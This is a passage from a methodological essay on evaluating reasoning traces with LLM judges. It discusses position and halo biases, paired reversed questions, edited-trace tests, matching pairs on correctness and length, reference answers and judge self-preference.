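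The closest equivalent in an LLM judge is same-slot answering, where the judge names the same trace whether the question asks about a merit or a fault. The table compares the results on the five OGLS-SD questions for a judge that does this and a judge that rates trace A higher.

| Question | Judge that always answers "A" | Judge that prefers trace A |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger self-reflection | Names A, credits A | Names A, credits A |
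| More revision or backtracking | Names A, credits A | Names A, credits A |
| Better avoids overconfident mismatch | Names A, credits A | Names A, credits A |
| More confident continuation | Names A, credits B | Names B, credits A |
| More premature commitment | Names A, credits B | Names B, credits A |
| Points for trace A | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The first judge would have given trace A every point if there were no fault questions, and half the points if there were as many fault questions as merit questions. The OGLS-SD set has three merit questions and two fault questions, so A gets 60% of the points.

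That residue is smaller than it looks, because a real judge would answer by reflex only some of the time. Suppose method X always sits in slot A, a share *d* of the answers are a reflex "A", and the remaining answers credit X at a rate *p*. Then X scores

- *d* + (1 − *d*)*p* on merit questions, and
- (1 − *d*)*p* on fault questions, after reversal.

The reflex contributes 0.6*d* to an average over three merits and two faults, compared with 0.5*d* for a balanced set. If a fifth of the answers are reflexes, the imbalance adds two percentage points. That would not overturn a clear result, but asking about equal numbers of merits and faults removes the imbalance and has no drawback.

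The difference between the two lines is more useful than their average because it equals *d*. If slot A gets 62% of the points on merit questions and 48% on fault questions, about 14% of the answers are reflexes. This estimate assumes the judge's real preference is equally strong on both kinds of question, which is most plausible when one question is the exact opposite of the other.

In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the same subtraction to a different habit. They asked language models whether using a tool was a wise choice, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and most models answered "Yes" less often than they should have. This could reflect caution about acting or a bias toward the word "No", so they also asked whether using the tool was a mistake, where "No" means go ahead. A cautious model stays cautious under the new wording, while a model biased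 toward "No" appears eager to act. Of the 16 models tested this way, most of the apparent caution in four came from the bias toward "No", and the other twelve were cautious under both wordings. These models were deciding whether to act, not judging, so the proportions may not carry over to judges. But in those four, a bias toward one word was large enough to look like a real disposition until the question was reversed.

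If the script omits the reversal, or the judge overlooks the word "less" in a question, one method will appear ahead on merits and behind on faults, just as it does with same-slot answering. Showing each pair in both orders distinguishes same-slot answering from the other two errors, because only same-slot answering produces a pattern that flips when the traces change places. Averaging over both orders also removes the effect of same-slot answering on the win rates, as the section on running the judge explains, so a team that does this needs balanced questions mainly as a diagnostic.

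### The halo effect

A person who wants to seem calm will disagree with "I worry a lot" and agree with "I am usually calm". Reverse-keyed items don't correct this bias, because the person answers each statement in whichever way looks best. A judge under a halo effect behaves similarly. If it favours one trace overall, it names that trace for the merits and the other for the faults, so the favoured trace scores five out of five after the fault answers are reversed.

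So mixing the questions may discourage a judge from repeating a letter, but it can't stop the judge from favouring a trace. It can even make this halo effect more persuasive, because five results that all favour the same trace, two of them from questions about faults, look like agreement between independent measures. An unbiased judge would probably give more mixed results, since some traces check a great deal and still commit too early.

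OGLS-SD's lead on the fault questions means that same-slot answering can't explain the whole result, whichever slot the new method was in. A halo effect could explain it if the OGLS-SD traces read better, or reached the right answer more often, and GPT-5.5 therefore favored them on the other questions too. But the traces may really contain more checking, more backtracking and later commitment to an answer, which would produce the same five win rates.

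### Questions that overlap

The five questions overlap by definition, so even a judge with no halo effect would not have produced five separate findings. The prompt lists backtracking as one kind of self-reflection, and it defines overconfident pattern mismatch as premature commitment that the trace never corrects. Confident continuation means carrying on without meaningful checking, which is close to the absence of self-reflection. A judge that has picked trace A for stronger self-reflection can therefore pick trace B for more confident continuation without rereading either.

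A pair of nearly opposite questions like this is a good consistency check. If a judge picks the same trace for both more checking and less checking, its answers contradict each other. But the two answers count as one piece of evidence, and charting them as separate bars makes the result look stronger than it is. The five OGLS-SD bars show perhaps two findings, one about checking and revising and the other about committing too soon, and even these overlap.

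Where confident continuation does differ from a lack of checking, the difference is harmful, because the definition mentions a "certain tone". In the shop problem from the first section, a judge that attends to tone would pick trace B as the more confident continuation, because it gives its first price flatly while trace A includes a "hmm". The answer would then count against trace B, even though it contains the only real check.

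### How closely the answers move together

Judges' scores on supposedly different dimensions are often almost interchangeable. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Thinking rate reasoning traces that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for multiple-choice questions. In a single reply, the judge gave marks out of 100 for logical coherence, completeness of steps, clarity, justification of the answer, and overall quality. Every pair of marks correlated at 0.9 or higher, so they sensibly analysed only the overall mark.

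Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, found the same thing in pairwise verdicts. Four judges compared chatbot answers with those of a reference model on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, although the prompt told the judges not to mix criteria. It is odd that the judges barely separated correctness from style, and odder that they barely separated conciseness from completeness, which should sometimes conflict.

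High correlations don't prove a halo effect, however, because good qualities often occur together. In the setting where Feuer and colleagues found these correlations, the models ranged from GPT-4 down to one with 125 million parameters, which was presumably worse at everything. Most of the traces in *Brittlebench* were good, with an average mark of around 89, so a small group of very bad traces could account for much of the correlation there. Traces from two methods of training the same model are far more alike. A judge's verdicts on them might be less correlated, or might depend even more on a general impression because the real differences are so small.

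Separating a halo from a real association requires knowing what the scores should have been. Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, used summaries, conversations and stories that people had already scored on several dimensions. They divided the texts into a group where the human score on the dimension of interest was close to the scores on the others and a group where it was far from them, as in a fluent summary that leaves out the main event. A judge that scores each dimension separately should agree with people equally well in both groups, while one that relies on an overall impression should do worse on the second.

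Every judge they tested did worse on at least some dimensions. GPT-5.4 Mini had the best combined result, but its correlation with the human scores still differed between the groups by 0.15 on average and by 0.20 on news summaries. Larger models agreed more closely with people but weren't reliably better at scoring each dimension separately. In one explanation, a judge asked to assess only a summary's relevance marked it down for being disjointed.

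This result is worrying for comparisons of reasoning traces, because a judge with a halo effect goes wrong most often on mixed traces, which are the informative ones. These traces check a lot but commit early, or never hesitate and never need to. Li and Chaturvedi studied scores for single texts, so the size of the effect in pairwise comparison is unknown, but I see no reason in their method for it to disappear when the judge compares two texts.

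Human markers also show halo effects. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), Sunkavalli had twelve models mark 977 Brazilian school essays on five competencies. He predicted each mark from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty, then measured whether the remaining errors were correlated across competencies. The average correlation was 0.26, with individual judges ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. In a preregistered comparison with trained human markers of English essays, the models did slightly worse.

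Then Sunkavalli had the models mark the same English essays as the people, and the result reversed. On one set of essays the median model had a halo of 0.19, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human markers. On another it was 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59. In the first analysis, the same human marks had given halos between 0 and 0.26, because the statistical model had been fitted to those marks alone. Sunkavalli now considers it an open question whether people or models have the bigger halo. Halo figures for a trace judge can therefore be compared only within a single study's design.

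### Asking which trace is worse

Reversed scoring assumes that a judge answers "which trace shows more premature commitment?" as accurately as it answers a question about a merit. Song, Zheng and Luo (2025), in *GRP*, tested this assumption for overall answer quality. They gave three judges from 2024 a set of 350 answer pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and asked either which answer was better or which was worse. The judges saw every pair in both orders and got credit only if they were right both times.

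| Judge | Asked for the better answer | Asked for the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.7% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57.1% | 59.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 66.0% |

On a second set of 270 pairs the gains were 0.7, 6.0 and 1.9 points. Song and colleagues attribute the improvement to thinking in reverse. Part of it may instead have come from the lack of a tie option in the reversed prompt, since a tie counted as wrong. Newer judges may also be less sensitive to the wording. Still, the experiment makes it unlikely that strong judges get confused when asked to look for the worse of two texts. The label for "Assistant A is worse" was "B>A", so the final verdict always showed which answer was better and nobody had to remember to reverse it.

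The gains suggest that a merit question and a fault question may differ in accuracy as well as direction. In the OGLS-SD set, the merits and the faults are also different behaviours. If a method did well on self-reflection and poorly on premature commitment, a reader couldn't tell whether the difference came from the behaviours or from the wording of the questions. Asking about the same behaviour in both directions solves this, because only the wording changes.

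### One call or several

Yang and colleagues put all five questions in one call. This saves compute because the judge reads the two long traces only once, but each answer becomes part of the text from which the judge produces the next one. If it names trace A for self-reflection, it can then name A for backtracking as well, simply because that is consistent with its earlier answer. A mirror-image question in the same call therefore tests little more than whether the judge processed the word "less" correctly, whereas asking it in a separate call tests whether the judge would reach the same view of the traces again.

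The evidence that separate calls reduce a halo is encouraging but mixed. In an exploratory test outside the registered plan, Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges mark each competency in its own call. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. Li and Chaturvedi found weaker evidence. Their judges normally assessed one dimension at a time, yet still showed all the dependence described above. When three of them assessed every dimension together, the average gap in correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.21 for Qwen3-32B, hardly moved for Llama 3.3 70B, and fell slightly for Gemma 3 27B. The two studies measure different things on different texts, so they don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that separate calls help some judges but don't fully solve the problem for any of them.

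Feuer and colleagues also compared the two approaches for pairwise verdicts. Asking about criteria one at a time changed the models' scores considerably but left their ranking largely the same. This is reassuring for a leaderboard of very different models, but less so for a comparison of two similar methods, where the win rate is the whole result and a shift of ten points could move it across 50%.

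Telling the judge to keep the dimensions apart is no substitute. When Li and Chaturvedi added an instruction that other dimensions should not influence the score, the average gap changed by 0.003 or less for all three judges. Editing the judge's explanation did help. A model removed the remarks that belonged to other dimensions, and the judge then gave a new score based on what was left. The gap shrank by about 0.02 for each judge, with almost no loss of accuracy. This was the only one of their remedies that worked consistently, though the improvement was modest.

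A similar step can be added to the procedure from the first section, in which the judge analyses each trace alone before comparing the two. The analysis can list the checks, withdrawals and unsupported conclusions under separate headings, with a quotation for each item. The call about backtracking then receives only the list of withdrawals from each trace. This should reduce the halo effect, because the judge doesn't see how elegant the rest of the trace was. Nobody seems to have tested this on reasoning traces, and it depends on the first analysis being right, since the later call can't recover a withdrawal that the analysis missed.

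The main argument for a single call is that it uses fewer tokens. Two traces of 8,192 tokens add up to about 16,000 tokens per call, so asking six questions separately takes nearly 100,000 per pair, and twice that if the judge sees both orders. Passing on short lists of quotations greatly reduces this. A team that can't run separate calls for every pair could run them on a random sample and compare the win rates with those from a single call. If the win rates agree, the single call is good enough.

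### A better set of questions

Given the problems so far, it seems better to ask about fewer behaviours and to ask about each one twice. This set of questions covers the three behaviours from the previous section.

| Behaviour | First wording | Opposite wording |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | Which trace does more to test its own earlier steps or assumptions? | Which trace does less to test its own earlier steps or assumptions? |
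| Backtracking | Which trace withdraws more of its own steps or approaches after finding fault with them? | Which trace withdraws fewer of its own steps or approaches after finding fault with them? |
| Premature commitment | Which trace relies more on conclusions or set-ups that it never checked? | Which trace relies less on conclusions or set-ups that it never checked? |

Each judge call contains one question, with the definition, exclusions and borderline example for that behaviour. The judge first quotes evidence from both traces, then answers A, B or "no difference". Confident continuation was dropped because it duplicated self-reflection and rewarded a hesitant tone, and overconfident pattern mismatch was dropped because it duplicated premature commitment. The prompt leaves out the correct answer, and the questions don't indicate which behaviours are desirable.

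Each behaviour has equal numbers of questions in the first wording and the opposite wording, so no question is left unpaired, and any habit the judge has of favouring one slot shows up separately for each behaviour. The first wording credits the trace that the judge names, and the opposite wording credits the other one. Suppose that over 100 pairs, the judge answers the first question about self-reflection by naming method X in 52 pairs, Y in 28 and neither in 20. On the opposite wording, it names X in 30 pairs, Y in 46 and neither in 24, so X gets 46 points and Y gets 30. Averaged over the two questions, X scores 49% and Y 29%, with 22% ties.

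These figures measure how often each method showed more of the behaviour. For premature commitment, a team that wants "higher is better" on its chart can swap the two methods' figures as the last step. It should also print the unswapped counts, including ties, so readers can redo the calculation.

The six answers still give only three results, and these aren't fully independent. A model usually checks a step before withdrawing it, so a trace with more backtracking will usually have more self-reflection too. This correlation comes from the reasoning itself, so rewording the questions won't remove it.

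### Testing the questions on edited traces

A halo effect can go unnoticed in ordinary pairs because nobody knows the right answers. An evaluator can test for it by changing one behaviour in a trace by hand, so that the right answers are known in advance, and asking the judge to compare the original with the edited version on every question. Li and Chaturvedi point out that such edits are hard to design for some dimensions, such as the relevance of a summary. The behaviours here are easier to edit because each one usually takes up only a sentence or two.

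Suppose the problem is to count the diagonals of an octagon, and this is the original trace.

> A corner has no diagonal to itself or to its two neighbours, which leaves 5 of the 8. Counting from all 8 corners gives 40, but that includes every diagonal twice, so there are 20.

Four edits are enough to show the method.

> Check added: ... so there are 20. The same rule gives a square 4 × 1 / 2 = 2, which is right.

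> Withdrawal added: ... Counting from all 8 corners gives 40, so there are 40. No, that includes every diagonal twice. There are 20.

> Support removed: Each corner probably has 5 diagonals. Counting from all 8 corners gives 40, but that includes every diagonal twice, so there are 20.

> Empty words added: ... so there are 20. Hmm, wait, let me double-check. Yes, 20.

The next table gives the answers that a good judge should return to the first wording of each question.

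| Edit | More self-reflection | More backtracking | More premature commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check added | Edited | No difference | No difference |
| Withdrawal added | Edited | Edited | No difference |
| Support removed | No difference | No difference | Edited |
| Empty words added | No difference | No difference | No difference |

The second row shows why a team should write down the expected answers beforehand. Adding a withdrawal also adds self-reflection, because withdrawing a step requires examining it. A judge that picks the edited trace on both questions is therefore right, but it would be marked wrong if the team had expected only one behaviour to change. The early claim of 40 doesn't count as a premature commitment, since the trace goes back and corrects it.

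A judge with a strong halo can get all four "edited" cells right, and it would then get a perfect score on a test made up only of real differences. It rates the trace with the added check higher overall, so it names that trace for self-reflection. It rates the trace with its support removed lower, so it names that one for premature commitment. Its errors all fall in the eight cells where there is no difference. There it reports extra backtracking that isn't in the text of the higher-rated trace, or names the other trace for premature commitment when both show it equally.

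Errors in those eight cells can also come from the tendency to avoid declaring ties that Tripathi and colleagues found. But a judge that picks a winner at random will choose the edited trace about half the time, while a judge with a halo effect will consistently choose the version that won on the behaviour that really changed. With a few dozen traces for each edit, the two patterns are easy to distinguish.

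The row with the empty words is worth counting separately, because a judge that names the edited trace there is responding to vocabulary. Adding any sentence also makes a trace longer, so a useful control is a version with a neutral sentence of the same length, such as a restatement of the problem. If the judge picks that version too, it is responding to length. The next section covers how to keep length and correctness from deciding the comparison.

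## Building the pairs and controlling what else differs

Two traces for the same problem can differ in how much checking they contain, but also in whether the answer is right, how long they are and whose style they resemble. A judge may respond to any of these differences, so the team has to decide how to build its pairs before querying the judge.

### Problems and rollouts

The problems should be hard enough that checking can reveal mistakes, but not so hard that neither trace makes progress. For this reason, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, sorted their training problems into four difficulty levels and sampled up to twice as many rollouts on the harder ones. For a later comparison of traces, they used OlympiadBench, where their models solved about 70% of the problems, and AIME 2024 and 2025, where they solved about 40%.

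Extra rollouts are a poor substitute for extra problems, because more pairs from one problem mostly give information about that problem. Li and colleagues took one pair from every problem before taking a second from any. OlympiadBench has 674 problems, so its 300 pairs cover about 300 of them. Each AIME has only 30, so its 150 pairs include about five from each problem.

Eight rollouts from each of the two models give 64 possible pairs per problem. The simplest choice is to shuffle the rollouts and pair them one-to-one, which gives eight pairs and uses each trace once. Judging all 64 pairs takes eight times as many judge calls and adds no new traces. Picking rollouts by reading them would let the team's expectations influence the data.

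### Length limits

A trace cut off at its length limit may never have committed to anything, so it can look less premature than a finished one. The cut-off trace also lacks any check that would have come at the end. If the new method produces longer traces, more of them will be cut off, and this alone can make the method score better on premature commitment and worse on self-reflection.

Both models should have the same length limit, high enough that few traces reach it, and the write-up should give the share of truncated traces for each method. Pairs with a truncated trace belong in a separate group. Truncated traces shouldn't count as ordinary wrong answers, because reaching the limit is a different failure from reasoning badly.

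Token limits during training can also affect the comparison. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, a small model learned chess from rewards for good moves alone, under three token limits. With a limit of 2,048, it often listed legal moves at length without analysing them. In that run, traces of 256 to 512 tokens were right 86% of the time, and those over 1,024 tokens only 27%. With a limit of 1,024, the model settled on traces of about 200 tokens and was about as accurate as with 2,048. With a limit of 512, training failed to converge. If two methods used different limits in training, the differences the judge finds may be due to the limits.

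### When the judge knows the answer

Which is larger, 2¹⁰ or 10³? Here are two invented traces.

> Right: Powers of 2 grow very quickly, so 2¹⁰ is larger.

> Wrong: 10 is a much bigger base than 2, so 10³ is larger.

Neither trace includes a calculation of either number, so they are equally premature. But a judge that can calculate that 2¹⁰ is 1,024 and 10³ is 1,000 may call only the second trace premature, which is the bias mentioned in the section on definitions. In a wrong trace, the judge can find the step that introduced the mistake, and that step looks hasty in hindsight.

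If the new method is more accurate, this bias makes it seem to commit later when it is only right more often. The comparison then partly repeats the accuracy figures it was meant to add to.

Leaving the answer out of the prompt is of limited help, because a judge that can follow competition mathematics can usually solve the problem itself. A more dependable control is to match the traces in each pair so that both answers are right or both are wrong.

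### The 600-pair study

Li and colleagues ran the clearest example of this design, comparing two models built on Qwen3-14B. Both were trained on worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Before that, one of them also went through Cognitive Pairwise Training (CPT), which used 70,352 comparisons of reasoning traces, each with a verdict and a short explanation from the much larger Qwen3-235B. CPT was meant to teach the model what sound reasoning looks like.

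Qwen3-235B then compared the two models' traces. It received the problem, the correct answer, and both traces with their final answers. It gave one overall verdict based on correctness, logical soundness, clarity and efficiency. The win rates below leave out ties and pairs without a consistent verdict, and they correct for the order of the traces.

| | Pairs built | Pairs with a winner | Win rate for CPT |
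|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 341 | 144 | 49.9% |
| Both wrong | 259 | 103 | 64.6% |
| All | 600 | 247 | 55.9% |

The pairs are matched so that both answers are right or both are wrong, so CPT's higher accuracy cannot explain the 55.9%. The judge favours CPT only when both models fail and shows no preference when both succeed.

However, the 64.6% depends heavily on AIME 2025, where CPT won 30 of the 36 decided pairs in which both answers were wrong. On the other two sets together it won 37 of 67, or 55%, and on AIME 2024, the same contest a year earlier, it won 18 of 34. Since the AIME 2025 pairs come from at most thirty problems, a few problems may account for much of the result.

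The two groups also contain different problems. The sampling procedure chose a pair with two right answers whenever a problem had one, and a pair with two wrong answers otherwise, so the "both wrong" group tends to contain harder problems. CPT's advantage in that group could come from problem difficulty rather than from how the models fail.

The judge was also asked about overall quality rather than checking. Li and colleagues sorted the phrases in its explanations and listed "restarts", "abandons" and "trial and error" as criticisms, so a trace could lose for backtracking. A team that wants to measure backtracking can reuse the matched pairs, but it needs its own questions.

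### What matching leaves out

Suppose the new model solves a problem in seven of its eight rollouts and the old model in two of eight. The 64 possible pairs divide as follows:

| | Old model right | Old model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **New model right** | 14 | 42 |
| **New model wrong** | 2 | 6 |

Matching on correctness keeps the 14 pairs in which both models are right and the 6 in which both are wrong, and discards the other 44. In 42 of the discarded pairs, only the new model is right. If it succeeds by catching mistakes that the old model misses, the difference in checking should be most visible in these pairs. All six "both wrong" pairs use the new model's only failure, which may be the one time it didn't check.

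Training changed how often the model is right, so selecting traces by correctness means selecting on something the training affected. The new model's selected traces are no longer a fair sample of what it writes, which can bias the comparison in either direction. Selection can hide an improvement in checking, as above. If only incorrect traces are kept, it can also leave the new model with traces from only the hardest problems, where any model would hesitate a lot.

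In the 600-pair study, this drawback is probably small because the two models' accuracies differed by no more than four percentage points on all three sets. It would be much larger for a method that doubled accuracy.

The remedy is to judge the mismatched pairs as well and report all four cells separately. If the new model wins 60% of the matched pairs and 85% of those where only it was right, readers can see how much the verdict varies with correctness. The cell where only the old model was right is small but useful, because a judge that still finds more checking in the new model's traces there is not just favoring the trace with the correct answer.

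### Other ways to control for accuracy

Some teams compare only traces that reach correct answers. In *The Weakest Link*, Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained small models to imitate a larger model's reasoning, and wanted to catch answers that were right for bad reasons. For example, one model they trained on final answers alone, using a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, calculated 4.76 and rounded it to 5, which happened to be correct. In their pairwise prompt, they tell the judge that both answers are correct and ask it to compare the steps.

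This worked well for their purpose. On one mathematics benchmark, the GRPO model and the model trained with their new method were almost equally accurate, at 34.84% and 34.86%, but the GRPO model won only 25.5% of its comparisons and the new one won 56.2%. Telling the judge that both answers are right also means it doesn't have to assess correctness, and it gives neither trace an advantage.

But keeping only pairs in which both models are right excludes every failure. Two models that are each right 35% of the time can both be right on at most 35% of their pairs, and those pairs come mostly from easier problems. This is a serious loss for measuring premature commitment, because the harm it does is in the wrong answers it leads to.

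The chess study in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* matched the models by accuracy instead of matching the traces. Developers save copies of a model during training, so a team can pick a copy of the new model that is as accurate as the old one, then compare their traces on every problem. In the study, one model was rewarded only for its moves, and the other was also rewarded for verifiable claims in its reasoning. Their accuracies were 50.7% and 50.5%, but three judges gave the first model's traces an average score of 2.58 out of 5 and the second's 3.42. A copy of the first model from the same point in training as the second scored 2.61, so the amount of training doesn't explain the gap.

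Matching copies equalizes the models' accuracy only on average, so the judge still compares right answers with wrong ones on individual problems. The comparison may also involve a copy that nobody intends to use. Other differences remain too: the second chess model had first learned a fixed layout from synthetic traces, which probably helped its clarity scores.

### Whether to show a reference answer

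There is good evidence for including the correct answer in the prompt, at least for judging whether answers are right, although the previous sections advised leaving it out. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions with worked answers, and added 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning. Experts marked 1,200 model responses as right or wrong. Five judges then had to pick the right response from pairs of one right and one wrong.

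The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

| | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions GPT-4o could answer | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Questions it couldn't answer | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

So a judge without a reference was reliable mainly on questions it could answer itself. Using its own answer as a reference made it less reliable on the others, because it was then comparing responses with a wrong answer. It also made judges more lenient towards their own responses. Whether a reference was correct mattered more than who wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, average agreement across the judges was 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answers, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with human answers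 edited to be wrong. Krumdick and colleagues also found that 15 of the 40 references supplied with the mathematics and reasoning questions were wrong or had invalid reasoning.

These judges were looking for the right answer, though, which a judge of reasoning behaviour shouldn't do. A judge can spot a withdrawn step without knowing whether the final answer is right. Premature commitment is harder to judge, because the judge must decide whether a conclusion had enough support. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) argues that a model that can't tell whether an answer is right is unlikely to assess the reasoning well, since checking many steps is usually harder than checking one answer.

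The best solution is to use a judge that can solve the problems without help. A team can test this by asking the judge to answer them in separate calls. If it can, the team can leave the reference answer out of the comparison. If no available judge is strong enough, the team can supply a verified reference answer for matched pairs, where the judge can't use it to pick out the trace with the right answer.

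Even then, the reference answer can lead the judge to favour a trace that is nearly right. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the correct answer was 62 and the traces ended at 69 and 70. The judge preferred the first because it had set up the right equation and made a mistake only at the end, while the second jumped to its answer. The jump is a fair reason to mark the second trace down, but having the right equation doesn't show how much a model checked.

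### Length

Checking makes a trace longer, so a judge that always picked the longer trace would often be right about which one shows more self-reflection. Judges do tend to prefer longer responses. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a comparison of spoken dialogue systems, reports this preference as 17.3% for language model judges and 12.9% for human judges.

Li and colleagues found no sign of this bias when they looked at all the pairs together. The two models' traces were about equally long, with medians of 9,734 and 9,648 characters, and the longer trace won only 45% of the decided pairs. The result was different when they separated the pairs by relative length.

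- When both answers were right, CPT won 82.7% of the pairs in which its trace was much shorter and 20.0% of those in which it was much longer.
- When both were wrong, it won 96.2% of the pairs in which its trace was much longer.

They conclude that length doesn't explain the verdicts. They argue that CPT's much longer traces would have done well in both groups if the judge simply rewarded length. They also read the pairs and found that CPT's wins among wrong answers usually came when the other model stopped early, with "I don't know" or a forced one-line answer.

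This rules out a judge that always prefers more text, but not one that prefers short traces when the answers are right and long traces when they are wrong. Such a judge would produce the same figures, and its two preferences would roughly cancel in the overall 45%. Within each group, length still predicts the verdict very strongly.

There are good reasons why it might. Efficiency was one of the four criteria, so the judge had instructions to favour shorter traces when all else was equal. And a real attempt at a problem is better than none. But a model can persist without checking its work. When a trace ends in "I don't know", the model has committed to no answer, so on a question about premature commitment that trace should beat a long one that ends in an unsupported answer. It is also a little odd that ending in "I don't know" counts against the other model, since CPT is meant to help models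 recognise when they can't answer.

The effect on the headline result could be large. If 96.2% is a plain share of pairs, at least 26 pairs had a much longer CPT trace. If there were exactly 26, CPT won 25 of them, which leaves 42 wins in the other 77 "both wrong" pairs, or 55%. That figure would be lower if the group was larger.

### Matching and adjusting for length

One control is to pair only traces of similar length, for instance within 20% of each other. With eight rollouts from each model this is often possible. The other is to keep all the pairs and estimate what the win rate would be at equal length. *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes the standard version, which the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark uses for chatbot answers. It fits a logistic regression that separates the effect of length from the effect of quality, then sets the length difference to zero. A simple form for traces is

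log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × log(new trace's length / old trace's length),

where *p* is the probability that the new method wins. At equal length the last term is zero, so the adjusted win rate is 1 / (1 + e^−*a*).

This rough illustration uses the pairs in which both answers are right and assumes that "much shorter" means half as long and "much longer" means twice as long. Win rates of 82.7% and 20.0% correspond to log-odds of 1.56 and −1.39. Their midpoint is 0.09, which gives an adjusted win rate of 52%, so the two models are still about tied after the adjustment.

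The length adjustment needs a separate slope for each correctness group, because longer traces lose when both answers are right and win when both are wrong. A single slope fitted to all the pairs would average these two trends and might come out close to flat. The adjustment would then change almost nothing, which would wrongly suggest that length doesn't matter.

Both controls have a deeper problem because length is partly a result of the behaviour being measured. A model that starts checking its work will write more. Matching on length then selects that model's least thorough traces, or the old model's most rambling ones, and adjusting for length subtracts some of the real improvement. A team should report both the raw win rate, which shows which method's traces contain more checking, and the adjusted rate, which shows which method's traces contain more checking for their length. A method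 that leads only on the raw rate may still be checking more.

To measure the judge's own bias, which neither rate shows, the team needs pairs whose right answer it already knows. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as the judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer, minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) builds test pairs that suit this measure, some with a correct long solution and a wrong short one, and others with the reverse. The team can also use the edited traces from the previous section. In half of the pairs, the editor pads the trace that checks less until it is the longer of the two. A judge that is right on 95% of the unpadded pairs and 70% of the padded ones has a length bias of 25 points.

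Using a judge that reasons before giving a verdict also helps. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that such models are less affected by length and order than models that don't reason first.

### Names, labels and style

Removing the models' names from the prompt is easy and worthwhile. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) attached labels to answers and found that judges favoured those marked as recent. They also preferred answers labelled as coming from an expert, then a human, then a language model, then an unknown source. The judges almost never mentioned the labels in their explanations, so reading the explanations won't reveal the problem. The same automatic rules should remove dates, file names, special markers and phrases like "as a Qwen model" from both methods' traces.

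Removing authorship labels prevents the bias that the labels cause, but not any bias that comes from a judge recognising its own style. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models make selections instead of writing text, so there was no style to recognise. The judges didn't favour their own selections when there were no labels. Adding labels made them raise the scores of selections marked as their own and lower the scores of those marked as another's, regardless of who had made them.

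Removing a model's name from a reasoning trace leaves the model's style in place. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing the names reduced this gap by only about 8%. Judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family by about the same amount.

Mechanical edits are a safer way to make the traces' style more alike than having another model rewrite both, because that model might remove hesitations or withdrawn steps that the judge has to count. A team can then ask the judge to guess which method produced each trace. If it does much better than chance, the comparison isn't blind, even if the prompt omits identifying details.

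### When self-preference does harm

A model may prefer its own answers because they are correct. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei et al., 2025) used problems with checkable answers to separate legitimate self-preference from harmful self-preference. Eleven judges compared their own anonymous responses with those of seven other models. A judge's preference for its own response is legitimate when that response is right and the other is wrong, and harmful when its own is wrong and the other is right.

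When strong models preferred their own responses, they were usually right. On a mathematics benchmark, when only one of the two responses was correct and Qwen2.5-72B picked its own, its choice was correct 97% of the time. But when its own response was wrong and the other was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time. In such cases, stronger models tended to pick their own response more often than weaker ones did. Writing out long reasoning before the verdict made models less likely to make this mistake.

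The 86% probably reflects both self-preference and ordinary error. A judge that got a problem wrong is likely to rate its own wrong answer as correct, and might favour another model's trace that reached the same answer. Matched pairs prevent this problem because they never compare a wrong answer with a right one, but they don't remove a preference for familiar writing. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that self-preference was stronger for outputs that judges recognised as their own. On two of its benchmarks, the bias also grew with the length of the output, which suggests that long traces may be more affected.

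In most comparisons of training methods, the judge wrote neither trace and both models come from the same base, so any bias toward that model family should largely cancel out. This does not remove bias from a connection between the judge and only one of the methods.

### A judge that helped with the training

*Preference Leakage* (2025) describes one such connection. A judge may give a student model inflated scores if it is related to the model that generated the student's training data, for instance if it is the same model or one from the same family.

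This problem is especially acute in the 600-pair study. Qwen3-235B wrote the verdicts and explanations used in CPT, then judged whether CPT had improved the traces. Both models were also trained on Qwen3-235B's worked solutions, but only the CPT model was trained on its verdicts and explanations. Li and colleagues present the reuse as an advantage because it keeps the analysis aligned with the training signal. It makes the study a good test of whether the model learned the judge's standards, but weaker evidence that the reasoning improved by other standards.

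The tie on right answers counts against the simplest form of this worry, since a judge that generally favoured the model it helped train should have favoured it there too. The judge's standards might still matter more for wrong answers, where there is more to criticise. Li and colleagues checked the judge against human experts and found moderate agreement, but using a judge with no part in the training would have addressed the problem more directly.

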